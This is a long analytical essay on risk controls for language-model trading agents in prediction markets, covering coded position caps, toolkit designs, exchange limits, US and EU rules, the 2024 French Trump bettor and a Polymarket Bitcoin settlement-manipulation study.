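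Code outside the models enforced several limits. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market, measured by what it had paid. The code checked that the account could cover each trade and its fees, and it blocked borrowing and transfers between accounts. Advice on sizing positions and managing the portfolio appeared only in the instructions.

Wang and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that models frequently ignored such advice while the coded limits held. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models followed the advice, so their paper supports the claim about the coded limits better than the claim about the advice. Their results do show that the advice left the models a lot of discretion. With the same instructions and the same cap, Grok 4.20 lost as much as $927.64 on a single settled position, while GPT-5.2 lost at most $124.12.

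The cap of 15% per market did not stop related positions from losing together. On 11 February, Grok 4.20's account fell by 8.99% in just over five hours when several correlated positions settled against it. Under this cap, an agent can still put its whole account into seven markets that depend on the same weather system.

A 10% drawdown halt would have blocked new positions once Grok 4.20's account fell below $10,399, which is 10% under its 6 February peak of $11,554.85. The account was already below that level before the fall on 11 February. The halt could not have prevented losses on open positions, but it would probably have prevented much of the later decline to $7,999.

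The same model had made 10.9% in an earlier 23-day run, during which its account never fell more than 4.1% below its peak, so a 10% halt would not have interfered. But a budget tied to the model's track record would have grown after that run, just before the model lost 20%.

The list of permitted markets may have increased the losses. On Kalshi, the models could trade only 29 series of contracts, and 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions were about the weather, which most of the models forecast badly. On Polymarket, where they could choose from the whole exchange, they lost an average of 1.1% between 9 February and 9 March. Zhang and colleagues put the average Kalshi loss over the same weeks at 22.6%, and say they cannot tell whether better choices or more favourable prices explain the difference. The 22.6% figure is hard to reconcile with an average loss of about 11% after 14 February.

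### Why advice and accuracy are not enough

An instruction to limit position sizes may not protect an account even if the model follows it perfectly. In the Bitcoin episode that Arora and Malpani replayed, 23 contracts depended on the same price, so a model that followed their advice to keep each position to 20% of its money could still have bet the whole account on that price. The account fell by as much as 36% from its peak and finished the episode down 6.5%.

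In the same episode, Arora and Malpani found that a simple rule made 6.4%, with a largest fall of 3.2%. The rule bought a contract when its price fell unusually far below its recent average and sold when the price rose unusually far above that average. Nearly all of the rule's profit across the four episodes came from this one, so the result does not prove that the strategy is reliable, but it does show that heavy losses were avoidable in that market.

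Agents trading perpetual futures, which let traders borrow to increase their bets, provide more direct evidence about instructions. If losses use up too much of a trader's deposit, the exchange closes, or liquidates, the position. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes an attempt to make agents more careful by requiring them to state how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position.

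*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports that the agents stated the distance to liquidation in only 45% of cases and chose the same position sizes anyway. Positions for which they stated it ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Stating the distance probably did not cause the extra liquidations, since agents seem to have done it more often when they were trading aggressively. A fixed software setting determined the dangerous part of the trade, and no calculation in the model's answer could change it. The researchers conclude that the fix belongs in the order-handling code.

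Better forecasts do not remove the need for code that enforces limits outside the model. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. The training rewarded correct answers regardless of how much the price moved. The model became more accurate than the untrained version but earned a lower return in simulated trading. Wang and colleagues report a return of −14.8% for the most accurate agent in their study.

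A trader who is often right can easily still lose money. An agent that gains 1% on each of three days and loses 5% on the fourth is right 75% of the time but has lost about 2%. The result comes from a small model in one market, but it is a reason not to raise an agent's budget just because it makes more correct predictions.

### Where public toolkits draw the line

Gnosis, which develops blockchain software, publishes prediction-market-agent-tooling, a toolkit for building prediction-market agents. According to the toolkit's *DeployableTraderAgent Class*, a shared trader class checks the agent's balance, screens markets, places trades and keeps logs, while the developer adds the code that makes the forecast.

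The developer can also replace the methods that choose the stake and build the trade. In one of the toolkit's examples, an arbitrage agent does this to set its own fixed stake. The shared class therefore provides defaults that the rest of the agent can override, so it doesn't enforce risk limits. The defaults are at least cautious. *Betting strategies* explains that an agent places only tiny bets if its developer doesn't choose a strategy.

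The toolkit can also limit price impact. *Kelly betting* describes a setting that limits how far above the current price an agent may buy. The default is 10%, so an agent buying at 50 cents may pay up to 55 cents. The setting is meant to protect the trader from bad prices, and some example agents use much looser limits, up to 138%. A 70% limit has no effect on contracts that cost more than about 59 cents, because the highest permitted price is then above a dollar.

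The documentation also presents halving the maximum stake as a way to make half-Kelly bets. This works only if the maximum was already limiting the bet. If the full Kelly bet is $2, reducing the maximum from $5 to $2.50 leaves the bet at $2.

Hummingbot's *Architecture* describes a clearer division of control in Condor, a framework for trading agents whose examples mostly involve cryptocurrency. An agent may suggest changes to its settings, such as which pair of currencies to trade, but the user has to approve them. Only the user can change the limits. The example agent may hold positions worth up to $500 in total, place orders of up to $100 and lose up to $50 in a day.

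Condor checks these limits at two points. Before each trading cycle, it checks the day's loss, the account's fall from its peak and the cost of running the model. If any is too high, it does not call the model. Before each new position, it checks the size of the order, the total exposure and the number of open positions.

Condor's daily loss limit counts only realized losses, so a prediction-market position that has become nearly worthless would not count until the agent sold it or the event resolved. The separate drawdown limit may catch the loss earlier. Condor's halt also stops the model from running, so the model cannot close a bad position, whereas Raven-Agent's halt blocks only new positions.

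### What general code cannot know

General control code can add up the money in two contracts, but it cannot determine from their prices whether the same event would make both lose. Raven-Agent's cap on each event covers obvious cases, such as oil reaching $100 and oil reaching $110. On 20 March, its three recommendations were that oil would not reach $100, that Bitcoin would not fall to $65,000 and that Benjamin Netanyahu would not leave office by the end of June. These are separate events, but a widening war in the Middle East could plausibly have affected all three.

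Code can read the order book, but the offers listed there are an imperfect measure of how easily a price moves. Market makers can withdraw their offers before an order arrives, and the order book does not show whether anyone will correct the price afterwards. Two markets may each have $500 of contracts on offer, but one may attract new offers within seconds while the other has no active traders until the next day.

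General code also cannot detect whether the agent's owner can influence the outcome. Suppose a company's agent buys contracts on whether the company will launch a product by June. The market is permitted and the order is below the limit, so the gate approves it, even though the owner may be able to decide the result. The code can account for such conflicts only if someone enters them, which a dishonest owner will not do.

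The forecasting model can help with the first two problems if it is allowed only to tighten limits. It could flag two contracts as related, and the code would then make them share one cap. But it should not be able to raise a limit by classifying two contracts as unrelated, because the same mistaken reasoning could produce both that classification and the forecasts. If the model flags too many contracts as related, the agent will miss some good trades, but its losses will stay within the original limits.

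### Protecting the owner and protecting the market

All five of Raven-Agent's limits protect the owner's money, but none directly limits how far the agent moves a price. In an LMSR market with b = 1000, a $200 order risks 2% of a $10,000 bankroll but moves a price of 0.50 by nine points. Keeping the move to two points would require capping the order at about $41.

The right cap also depends on the starting price and the market's liquidity. The table shows how much an agent can spend on YES before the price rises by two points:

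| Starting price | b = 100 | b = 1000 | b = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $2 | $21 | $213 |
| 0.50 | $4 | $41 | $408 |
| 0.90 | $22 | $223 | $2,231 |

A fixed $200 limit is far too loose to protect the price in most of the thinner markets and needlessly strict in some of the deeper ones.

The 15% cap in Prediction Arena allowed a model with $10,000 to spend $1,500 in one market. In an LMSR market with b set to 1000, spending that much would move the price from 0.50 to 0.89. Kalshi uses order books, so this is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues state that the models' trades were too small to affect prices materially, but they do not measure the effect. They also report that orders often failed because no contracts were available at the requested price, which suggests that some markets were thin.

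Under a limit on price impact, the largest permitted order would depend on the market. On an LMSR, the gate can calculate that size from the price formula. On an order book, it can attach a maximum price to the order. If 500 contracts are on offer at 62 cents or less, an order with a 62-cent maximum can buy no more than those 500. The exchange would enforce the maximum even if the offers changed after the gate checked them.

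If this applied to each order separately, it would merely slow an agent down, as a price-change limit would. On an LMSR, the gate can cover repeated orders by limiting the agent's total holding. With b = 1000 and a starting price of 0.50, buying 80 contracts moves the price by two points, so an agent limited to holding 80 could not push the price further in its next cycle.

As with other caps, the effects of separate copies add up. Twelve copies that each bought 80 contracts would raise the price to 0.72. This can help if the agents are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulations in which replacing traders who acted at random with copies of a language model brought the price closer to the asset's true value. Agreement among the agents helped when they shared accurate information, but a gate inside one agent cannot check whether the information is accurate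 or how many other agents are acting on it.

Owners also have a financial reason not to set such a strict limit. Suppose the agent correctly believes that the event has a 60% chance. Spending $200 from a starting price of 0.50 gives an expected profit of about $20, but a two-point limit on price impact reduces that to about $7. The owner gives up most of the expected profit to protect other people from the agent's mistakes, even though its forecast is correct in this case.

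## Limits in force on live exchanges

An exchange can limit all its customers in ways that an agent's owner has a financial reason to avoid. Exchanges range from capping each trader at $500 to setting no cap.

### What each venue caps

The oldest caps are the tightest. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, the Iowa Electronic Markets let each trader invest at most $500, and PredictIt, which lists political contracts, long limited each trader to $850 per contract. PredictIt's limit rose to $3,500 in 2025. Both venues have operated under no-action letters, in which CFTC staff agree not to recommend enforcement if a venue meets certain conditions. PredictIt's original letter also allowed at most 5,000 traders per contract, which limited the total at stake in each contract to $4.25 million. The 2025 terms removed the limit on the number of traders.

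Newer venues set limits separately for each contract, and *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports that some reach millions of dollars for eligible participants. Kalshi announced that it could take single trades of up to $100 million. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) lists Kalshi as having no cap, which is formally incorrect but close to true in practice for nearly all its customers.

| Venue | Most that one trader can put in |
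|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | $500 |
| PredictIt | $850 per contract until 2025, then $3,500 |
| Kalshi | Varies by contract, with larger limits for eligible participants |
| Polymarket's offshore exchange | No cap |
| Polymarket's US exchange | Set by the exchange under the same federal rules as Kalshi |
| Manifold | The balance in the account |

These caps apply equally to orders placed by people and by programs. Manifold comes closest to having a rule for bots. It labels known bot accounts, and its developer documentation has listed a limit of 500 requests a minute per IP address. The label lets other traders see that they are betting against a bot, but it does not restrict the bot's bets.

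Kalshi and Polymarket also limit how many requests a program can send in a given time, and Kalshi has offered higher limits to accounts that trade more. These limits mainly restrict market makers and arbitrage bots, which have to keep updating their orders, whereas a forecasting agent can move a price a long way with a single request.

Fees vary with trading style. On Polymarket's short-term cryptocurrency contracts, only the taker pays a fee, and the maker can earn a rebate. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports that the fee is highest at even odds, where it reached about 1.8% at the end of March 2026. At that rate, a forecasting agent that buys $200 of contracts at 50 cents as a taker would pay about $3.60, while a market-making bot on the other side would pay nothing.

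### What US law requires

Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange are designated contract markets, the legal category that also covers futures exchanges. Federal law gives such exchanges several duties that bear on a trader's influence:

- They may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation".
- They must monitor trading in real time.
- They must adopt position limits or accountability levels for each contract, where these are necessary and appropriate.

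In March 2026, CFTC staff sent exchanges an advisory that repeated the duties on manipulation and monitoring, according to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026).

Unlike a limit, an accountability level can be exceeded, but the trader must then explain the position if the exchange asks, and the exchange can order the trader to stop adding to it. This could suit a well-informed forecasting agent, which a fixed cap would stop whether its forecast was right or wrong. But explaining the position is difficult for the agent's owner if the only reason for it is a number from a language model.

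The CFTC sets position limits for only 25 physical commodities, such as corn, crude oil and gold. Each exchange therefore sets the limits for its own event contracts, although it earns fees from the large traders a strict limit would restrict.

The ban on manipulation applies directly to traders, but a violation generally requires intent or recklessness. An owner whose agent moves the price by 20 points because it misjudged an event in good faith has not broken the ban. Of the duties listed above, only position limits and accountability levels restrict trades based on an honest mistake.

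US law does not generally require people who trade with algorithms to register. In 2015 the CFTC proposed registration for some algorithmic traders, along with rules on access to their source code, but it withdrew the plan in 2020. It instead adopted principles that require exchanges to apply risk controls to all electronic orders before the orders are executed, and to report significant disruptions. These controls are meant to catch malfunctions, such as a program that sends the same order a thousand times, and would not necessarily stop an orderly series of purchases based on a bad forecast.

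### The 2026 rulemaking

The CFTC's main prediction-market rule of 2026 concerns which events exchanges may list. The agency asked for ideas in March, issued a proposal on 10 June, and published it two days later as *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). It approved the final rule on 4 December, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule takes effect after 60 days.

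Under the June proposal, the CFTC would review contracts on terrorism, assassination, war or gaming in two steps. It would first check that the contract depends on an event and involves one of the listed activities. It could then prohibit the contract only if it separately found that the contract was against the public interest. The proposal allowed 90 days for this review. The process can remove a contract, but it does not limit how much one trader may hold in the contracts that remain.

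The final rule also defines "gaming" as the game itself and rejects a broader definition based on betting. This matters because several states argue that sports contracts are gambling and fall under state law. Kalshi's general counsel called the rule a "game-changer" for litigation over this question, but the company has an interest in the outcome, and the Ninth Circuit has sided with Nevada. If the states win, sports contracts could be subject to gambling rules that vary by state.

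### European duties for algorithmic traders

European Union law puts duties on algorithmic traders as well as exchanges. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. Forecasting agents fit this definition.

A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its regulator and the trading venue. It must test its systems, keep records and set trading limits. The detailed rules require the firm to check the price, value and volume of each order before it reaches the venue, and to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The venue must be able to reject orders outside its own thresholds, and its members must mark which orders came from an algorithm and identify the algorithm.

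These rules legally require something like the risk gates that some owners build voluntarily. The marks would also help an exchange study the combined influence of related agents, which US exchanges have to infer from trading patterns. But two firms may give different identifiers to algorithms that run on the same language model, so the marks would not reveal every shared flaw.

Many of these duties do not apply to prediction markets. They fall on investment firms and members of trading venues, so a customer who runs an agent through a broker may have none, although the broker does. They also apply only if the contract is a financial instrument. A contract on official inflation figures can qualify, but one on an election probably does not, and several EU countries treat such bets as gambling. France's gambling regulator looked into Polymarket after the 2024 US election, and Polymarket then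 blocked users in France from betting.

### The French trader

That inquiry followed large bets on Donald Trump in October 2024, placed through four Polymarket accounts with names such as Fredi9999 and Theo4. Polymarket traced the accounts to one French trader. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* puts his bet at $45 million and reports that it temporarily raised Trump's price. Throughout that autumn, US election markets put Trump's chance of winning 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did.

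Manipulation was a reasonable suspicion, because a higher price could have encouraged Trump's supporters or donors and the money came from several accounts with no known owner. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested to the Wall Street Journal that manipulation was the likely explanation, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known.

The trader told the Journal that he only wanted to make money. He believed that polls were missing some of Trump's supporters, and he had commissioned surveys that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. He also bet that Trump would win the popular vote, which many observers considered unlikely. He won both bets. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) quotes the Journal's estimate that he would make almost $50 million. Blockchain analysts later found more accounts and estimated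 the profit at about $85 million.

Marginal Revolution also considers whether a whale could have pushed up the price to attract small traders and then sold to them at a profit. This would have been risky, because selling a position that large pushes the price back down. The trader kept his bets until the election. He also had no financial reason to want a high price while he was buying, since it made his remaining purchases more expensive.

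Private information is therefore the better explanation, but Trump's victory is weak evidence for it. A victory is only 1.2 times as likely under a forecast that gives him a 60% chance as under one that gives him 50%. The surveys, the trader's account of his motive and his decision to hold the contracts are stronger evidence, but nobody watching the price in October could see any of them.

A strict cap would have blocked these bets under either explanation. With PredictIt's current limit of $3,500, the trader would have needed almost 13,000 accounts to bet $45 million on one contract. The cap would have protected the market from a manipulator with the same budget, but it would also have left the trader's surveys with almost no effect on the price.

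### Capped and uncapped venues in the 2024 election

The 2024 election also allows a comparison between venues. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, analysed more than 2,500 political markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket during the final five weeks of the campaign. *Price as Focal Point* gives their accuracy figures for three of the venues, measured as the share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance. PredictIt, which had the strictest cap of the three, did best. But when *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* compared forecasts of the same national race day by day, PredictIt did worse than the uncapped markets:

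| Venue | Share of markets that beat chance | Average squared error, national race |
|---|---|---|
| PredictIt | 93% | 0.219 |
| Kalshi | 78% | 0.166 to 0.185 |
| Polymarket | 67% | 0.166 to 0.185 |

(The range covers four markets, which also include the Betfair exchange and British bookmakers.) The poll-based models had errors between 0.241 and 0.252.

The first measure depends heavily on which questions a venue lists. Suppose one venue lists only safe seats priced at 95 cents and another lists only close races priced at 60 cents. If both are perfectly calibrated, the first venue's prices will be on the right side of even odds 95% of the time and the second's only 60%. A venue can raise its score by listing easier questions.

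Comparing forecasts of one race avoids this problem but depends on a single result, so the ranking mostly reflects how much each market favoured the eventual winner. Giving Trump about a 53% chance throughout would produce an error of 0.219, and giving him about 59% would produce 0.166. If Harris had won, those forecasts would have had errors of about 0.28 and 0.35, and PredictIt would have had the lower error.

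Besides their caps, the venues also differ in fees, users and amounts of money, and a low cap itself discourages professional traders from joining. A market without a cap can still be too small to forecast well. Kalshi opened markets on 24 House races six days before the election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total. Their error was 0.241, compared with 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's model.

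There is better evidence about how a cap might reduce accuracy. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, so traders partly bet on the candidate they preferred. Among people who made more than 100 trades on Kalshi in 2024, the politics of a trader's home area had no connection with the direction of the bets. Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf argue in their paper that a low cap stops traders who care only about profit from outweighing partisans. This is plausible, but the comparison involves different elections and measures of partisanship, and the two exchanges supplied the data.

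Software may have done much of this correcting on Kalshi. Accounts with more than 5,000 trades over 33 days made up 79% of the volume and earned the highest returns of any group. That is more than 150 trades a day, which is hard to do by hand, although one large order can be recorded as many trades. A cap tight enough to limit those accounts might have made prices less accurate.

### When a trader can move the outcome

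Some contracts let a trader change what the contract pays without distorting its price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University, studies a Polymarket contract that launched on 12 February 2026. It paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin at the end of a five-minute period was at least as high as at the start. The scheme works as follows:

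1. The manipulator buys contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises.
2. If Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price near the end, the manipulator buys Bitcoin itself on a large exchange.
3. The purchase pushes the price above the starting level just long enough for the contract to pay.

Chainlink, a data service, supplied the settlement price by combining data from many exchanges. Using many exchanges offered only modest protection, because arbitrage narrows price differences between them within seconds.

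After the launch, the typical imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, was 50% higher in the last ten seconds of each period than expected from the earlier pattern. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was near even odds and a small push could change the result. Prices then reversed about a quarter of their move within ten seconds in the near-even periods, and about a tenth in the others.

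To find the likeliest cases of manipulation, the researchers took the tenth of periods with the largest late orders on Binance relative to earlier trading. When those orders went against the side that Polymarket favoured, the underdog won far more often than usual:

| Price of the favoured side, ten seconds before the end | Underdog's win rate in normal periods | Underdog's win rate after a large push in its favour |
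|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 41% | 65% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 29% | 68% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 18% | 54% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 9% | 54% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 1% | 34% |

Some of these orders may have reflected real news, which would also help the underdog, and most of the typical price move did not reverse. The researchers reject the explanation that market makers were buying Bitcoin to hedge their contracts, because the orders came in a burst at the end, often when the contract seemed almost decided and little was left to hedge.

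The amount of money involved is less certain. The researchers identify 821 wallets as manipulators, which made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods over two months and roughly broke even the rest of the time. But they selected wallets that had made at least $2,000 in those periods. Choosing the winners from 243,155 wallets would produce some of this pattern even if the profits came only from luck. The $8.2 million is therefore the profit of a group that probably includes manipulators, and it does not directly measure what manipulation earned.

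### The remedy Polymarket adopted

The paper's main proposal is to change the contract by either lengthening its period or settling it on a price averaged over time. A longer period gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so a push of a given size decides the result less often. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract supports this idea, as it increased the late imbalance on Binance by only 7% and caused no detectable reversal.

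Polymarket changed the settlement price for its five-minute contract in August 2026, first to a 30-second average and then, from 14 August, to a 60-second average. A price push in the last ten seconds now affects a sixth of the average, so it must be six times as large to have the same effect.

| Period | Increase in the late imbalance on Binance | Underdog's win rate after a push, when the favourite was above 0.90 |
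|---|---|---|
| February to April | 50% | 34% |
| May to 6 August | 30% | 27% |
| 14 August to October | 13% | 2.5% |

The late imbalance had fallen before the change, so averaging cannot explain the whole decline. However, the imbalance was concentrated in near-even periods until the change and not afterward, which is good evidence that averaging removed most of the incentive. The win rates are weaker evidence, because averaging also reduces the effect of honest late trades. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had started spreading their purchases over the full minute.

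They also mention position limits as a possible remedy. Suppose a push costs $2,000 and raises the chance of winning to 34% for contracts that cost 5 cents. Each contract then has an expected profit of 29 cents, so the manipulator needs about 6,900 of them to cover the cost of the push. A limit of 5,000 contracts would make the push unprofitable. A $500 budget limit would leave it profitable, because $500 buys 10,000 contracts at that price.

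A position limit works only if the manipulator cannot use several accounts, because one manipulation pays off for every account on the winning side. Settling on an average doesn't have this weakness and costs an honest forecasting agent almost nothing. Where traders can influence the outcome, changing the settlement rule is a better first step than limiting every trader's position.

### Identity checks and accounts under common control

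A trader can get around any cap by splitting a position across accounts that the exchange cannot link. Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange verify their customers' identities. On Polymarket's offshore exchange, an account is a blockchain wallet with no name attached, so the Bitcoin researchers had to treat every wallet as a separate trader.

When the CFTC applies its own position limits, it combines the accounts that one person controls or owns at least 10% of. It also combines the positions of people who trade under an agreement, even an unwritten one. An exchange using the same test would have treated the French trader's accounts as one.

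The test is less suited to copies of a forecasting agent. If a company places orders for its customers, it may control their trading, and the exchange could then combine their positions. If the customers run the same software themselves and have no agreement with each other, the exchange would probably count them separately.

New reporting rules should give the CFTC more information about who is trading. On 23 November 2026 it finalized a permanent reporting system for certain event contracts, replacing exemptions staff had granted since 2017. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that the rule comes with guidance on information that identifies traders. Some requirements begin 60 days after publication, and others no earlier than July 2027. The new data could help regulators find linked accounts, though a trader's name does not reveal which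 model an agent uses.

On 3 December, the CFTC also proposed rules for clearinghouses that deal directly with customers, without a broker. The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026) reports that the agency sees gaps in money-laundering controls under this arrangement. According to Coin Insider's *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Trading Incentive Rules*, the proposal would give each direct customer a designated intermediary to handle tasks such as onboarding. That could make duplicate accounts harder to open, but the rules are not final, and a trader might still use several intermediaries.

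Surveillance involves a different trade-off, between public trading data and known identities. Outsiders can see every trade on Polymarket's public ledger, but not the names behind the wallets. Kalshi knows its traders' names but does not publish data that would let outsiders follow a trader. Public data can lead to quick corrections. For example, the Bitcoin researchers posted their first version on 30 June 2026, the press reported it in mid-July, and Polymarket announced the new settlement rule on 30 July.

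### Exemptions for market makers

Exchanges often give market makers special terms because other traders depend on their offers. Kalshi has listed lower fees, different position limits and better access among the benefits of its market-maker programme. Such terms make sense because a market maker may buy and sell 100,000 contracts in a day and end up holding almost none, and a cap on its total trading would drive it away without protecting the price.

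If the exemption requires only registration, a forecasting agent could register as a market maker, quote both sides for part of the day and use the higher limit to bet on its own forecast. The exchange could prevent this by checking how the account trades. In their analysis, the Bitcoin researchers counted a wallet as a market maker only if at least 85% of its trades came from standing offers, it traded frequently, and its typical final position was no more than 20% of the contracts it had traded. An exchange could withdraw the exemption from any account that stopped meeting a test like this.

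A limit on net positions may require little exemption for market makers. In the Bitcoin contract, market makers together were typically short only about 1,350 contracts ten seconds before the end, while about 105,000 changed hands in a typical period. But a market maker in a year-long election contract can build up a much larger position before anyone takes the other side.

Coin Insider reports that the CFTC's December proposal identifies payments to market makers that reward aggressive volume targets, guarantee profits or cover losses as possible causes of manipulative trading. An agent whose losses the exchange refunds has less incentive to forecast accurately, and a budget limit based on its losses would hardly restrain it.

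The conflict of interest is greatest when the exchange owns the market maker. Kalshi has an affiliate that trades on its exchange, and *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* (Yang) reports that regulators are looking at such businesses. An exchange with a trading arm sets the limits, monitors compliance and profits from one of the traders it monitors. It may also have data on customers' orders that would be valuable to that arm. Applying the same published limits to the affiliate as to other market makers would help, but outsiders could verify the affiliate's compliance only if the exchange also disclosed its positions.
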